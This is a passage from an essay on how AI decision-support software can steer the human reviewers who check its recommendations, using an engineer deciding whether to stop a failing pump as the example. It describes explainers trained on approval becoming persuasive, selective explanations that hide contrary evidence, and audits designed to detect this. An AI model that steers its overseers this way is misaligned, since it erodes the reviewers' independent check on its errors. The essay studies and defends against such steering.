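Some people won't use the evidence at all. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each person. One group could click to see the AI's evidence for and against, and only 63 percent opened both every time. The group's estimates were no better than those of people working alone, and took about ten seconds longer. In the same year, Le and colleagues had found that a similar design improved decisions without slowing people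 down, but their task involved only six facts about a house, and some of the evidence was visible from the start.

Neither experiment tested experts making the kind of decision Miller had in mind. People's stated preferences about advisers are also a poor guide to what they will use at work. When Miller described the two friends, Bluster and Prudence, to an audience of more than 100, only three preferred Bluster, yet more than a third of Kornowicz's participants skipped some of the evidence that Prudence would have offered.

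An AI system can also steer people without stating a verdict. HD-RL's hints gave no verdict, but their wording could still suggest one. Software could list four strong readings that point to a failing bearing and one weak reading against it, and the engineer would know which conclusion the list was meant to support.

### Fixed formats and separate explainers

A fixed format prevents the software from choosing what each person sees. The plant decides on the explanation method, the order and the wording before any cases arise, and the same rules apply to everyone. For the pump, the rule might be to list every contribution of two points or more in order of size, whether it counts for or against stopping. The software then couldn't leave out the pressure reading (−3), which counts against stopping.

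The explanation method, like the layout, has to stay fixed. Otherwise, a provider could pick whichever method gives a convenient answer. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), this freedom lets a provider produce explanations that nobody can successfully challenge, even without designing them to fool a particular test.

Fixing the format reduces that freedom but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still chooses the format. If the supplier sets the cut-off at five points instead of two, the pressure reading disappears from every screen. A fixed list also leaves out anything the model doesn't use, such as the new coupling, unless the plant adds a line for recent work orders. The list will suit some engineers less well than a personalised one, so the plant gives up some of the benefit that selection can bring.

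Developers could address steering in training by using one model to make the recommendation and a second, trained only to report how the first reached its output, to write the explanation. They would score the second model on the faithfulness of its explanations and give it no access to the engineer's past decisions, so it could not learn what persuades her.

Keeping the models separate isn't enough if the explainer has the wrong objective. *Shielded RecRL* (2026) describes a system that recommends products and explains the recommendations. The system's designers prevent the explainer's training from changing the recommender, which keeps the rankings stable. But the explainer still learns from feedback, so if that feedback rewarded persuasion, the explainer could become more persuasive while the recommendations stayed the same.

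An explainer with too little information about how the recommender works can justify a recommendation with reasons the recommender did not use. In X-Selector, for example, the language model wrote support for every possible forecast. A plant should therefore test whether explanations change when the calculation does. If testers remove the service interval from the pump model and the explainer still cites the overdue service, its explanation does not reflect the calculation.

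### A stated objective and a full log

If a plant lets software choose explanations, it can require the supplier to state the objective in writing. The objective has to be more specific than "helping engineers decide" for anyone to check it. If it is "minimising expected lost hours, counting four for an inspection and 48 for a seized pump", a reviewer can recalculate the score of each explanation and see whether the software chose the best one. Reviewers will again learn the most from cases where the recommendation is probably wrong.

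Suppliers can easily write down a system's objective, although they may regard it as a trade secret. But the trained system may not follow that objective. An assistant trained on engineers' approval has an incentive to win approval, whatever objective its supplier wrote down.

To check the software's choices, the plant needs a log of what the engineer didn't see. For each case, the log would include every explanation the software evaluated, the response it predicted for each, the scores, and the versions of the models and the objective.

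Such a log is also a detailed record of how to influence one employee, so it would be safer to keep it from her managers and from anyone who trains the response model, and to delete it after a set period. The log contains the software's prediction of what she would have done after a different explanation, but finding out whether that prediction is right requires an experiment, however good the record-keeping is.

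### A randomised audit for the pump

In the audit, the software chooses an explanation for every recommendation as usual. The engineer sees that explanation in a random half of the sampled cases and the fixed list of contributions in the other half. Both the explanation and the list must be true, and the plant excludes emergencies from the audit. The software records its chosen explanation even when the engineer doesn't see it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) uses the term "silent deployment" for a similar practice, in which a tool's recommendation is recorded but hidden.

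The plant first compares how often she stops the pump in each half. Because the draw is random, the pumps in the two halves should be similar on average, so a large difference means that her decisions depend heavily on which explanation the software chooses. If she stops 85 percent of pumps after one true explanation and 50 percent after another, the decisions she signs depend as much on the explanation shown as on the condition of the bearing. The plant can make this comparison without knowing any outcomes.

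To find out whether the influence is harmful, the plant has to determine which recommendations were right. If she lets a pump run, the plant will know within the week whether it fails. If she stops it, an inspector who doesn't know which screen she saw can examine the bearing and judge whether it would have lasted. The inspector will sometimes be wrong, but should be wrong equally often for both screens.

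The table uses the earlier figures and shows three possible results for the chosen explanations.

| Result | Approves right ones | Approves wrong ones | Overall agreement | An approval is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 90% | 30% | 78% | 92% |
| Chosen explanations help her | 95% | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| Little change in the value of review | 95% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Warning | 95% | 85% | 93% | 82% |

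The warning sign is a rise in approval of wrong recommendations without a similar proportional rise for right ones. A plant that ranked the results only by agreement would put them in the opposite order and choose the most harmful one.

A change as large as the one in the last row would probably show up within about 100 recommendations, but smaller effects need far more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate for wrong recommendations from 30 to 45 percent, the plant would need about 160 wrong recommendations with each screen. When 80 percent of recommendations are right, that means about 1,600 recommendations in total, or a year's work for eight engineers. The audit can therefore assess the software's effect on a team much sooner than its effect on one person.

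Another difficulty is that people change as they use a system. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 studies of randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed these changes. They distinguish several effects, which the following invented figures illustrate. Suppose that engineers who have never used the adaptive screen approve 30 percent of wrong recommendations.

| Engineer's experience of the adaptive screen | Approves wrong ones | Difference from never using it |
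|---|---|---|
| Sees it for the first time | 45% | 15 points (immediate effect) |
| Has used it for six months | 85% | 55 points (global effect) |
| Used it for six months and has just lost it | 50% | 20 points (skilling effect) |

The remaining 40 points between the first day and the sixth month are the habituation effect. If an audit switched screens from case to case after six months, habits she formed with the chosen explanations would carry over to the cases with the fixed list. The audit would find something like 85 percent against 50 percent, a difference of 35 points, although the screen with the chosen explanations had added 55.

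Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose randomising people instead of cases. Some engineers would use the adaptive screen throughout, some would never use it, and others would start or stop at different times. In their simulations this removed the bias but made the estimates less precise, so a small plant might have too few engineers to learn much. Such a plant could still run the case-by-case audit and treat the result as a probable underestimate if its engineers are becoming less careful. Their framework also assumes the algorithm stays fixed during the trial, so the plant would have to stop the response model from learning until the audit ended.

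Deliberate errors in the training simulator can supplement the audit. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors canaries and suggest giving a reviewer who misses them a break or retraining. The plant can also monitor whether approvals get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for appraisals. The monitoring can also fail, because an engineer who knows that slow reviews count as careful can wait 30 seconds before clicking.

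Whoever runs the audit shouldn't benefit from a high approval rate. If the supplier's bonus depends on agreement, the supplier has a reason to prefer the result in the last row. So does the engineer if her bonus depends on how many cases she clears.

### Independence against correction

These safeguards conflict with using steering to correct a reviewer's bias, which it can do well. If the system has detected that the engineer dismisses vibration whenever a coupling is new, withholding that information keeps her judgment independent but leaves her bias in place.

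The best argument for correcting her is that independent judgement can be bad. Suppose her distrust leads her to approve only 60 percent of right recommendations and 20 percent of wrong ones. Of the recommendations she approves, 92 percent are still right, but she now rejects 32 of every 80 right recommendations instead of 8, and some of the pumps they concern will seize. An explanation that restored her original rates would prevent many of these errors without making her approval less informative.

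The case is even stronger when the reviewer's bias harms other people. A prisoner refused parole because of his ethnicity would gain nothing from knowing the decision was independent. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to decide whether to grant parole. When participants saw the AI's recommendations together with a chart of its possible ethnic bias, their decisions showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they judged alone.

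The chart may have contributed little. The researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations, and adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than those recommendations did alone. The chart's bias figures came from a random number generator, so they did not reflect a real flaw in the AI. Daish and colleagues show that people can become fairer with well-designed help, but a real system would first have to produce balanced recommendations.

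The best argument for keeping the engineer's review independent is that the system can't correct her without relying on its own view of the pump. If the coupling is making the vibration readings wrong, software that pushes her to take them seriously will pass its mistake on to the person who was supposed to catch it. The software may also have mistaken her caution for a bias. Miller adds that experts' intuition is often good, citing a study in which doctors who diagnosed digestive diseases by intuition did better than those who reasoned step by step. Software that treated every quick judgement as a bias would suppress some of the plant's best expertise.

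Making the correction between cases removes part of the conflict. Once a month, the plant could show the engineer that she had dismissed vibration on 20 pumps with new couplings and that 14 of those pumps had failing bearings. She could check those cases, dispute them or change her approach, and she would still make her own first judgement when the next alarm came. However, a monthly review would not help with a pump that is about to fail.

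For urgent decisions, the plant could let the software help the engineer while a colleague who hasn't seen the chosen explanation reviews the readings separately. With the approval rates from the warning example, approval from both would raise confidence to 93 percent. The colleague's approval alone would raise it to 92 percent, so the plant would be paying for two reviews but gaining little from the engineer's.
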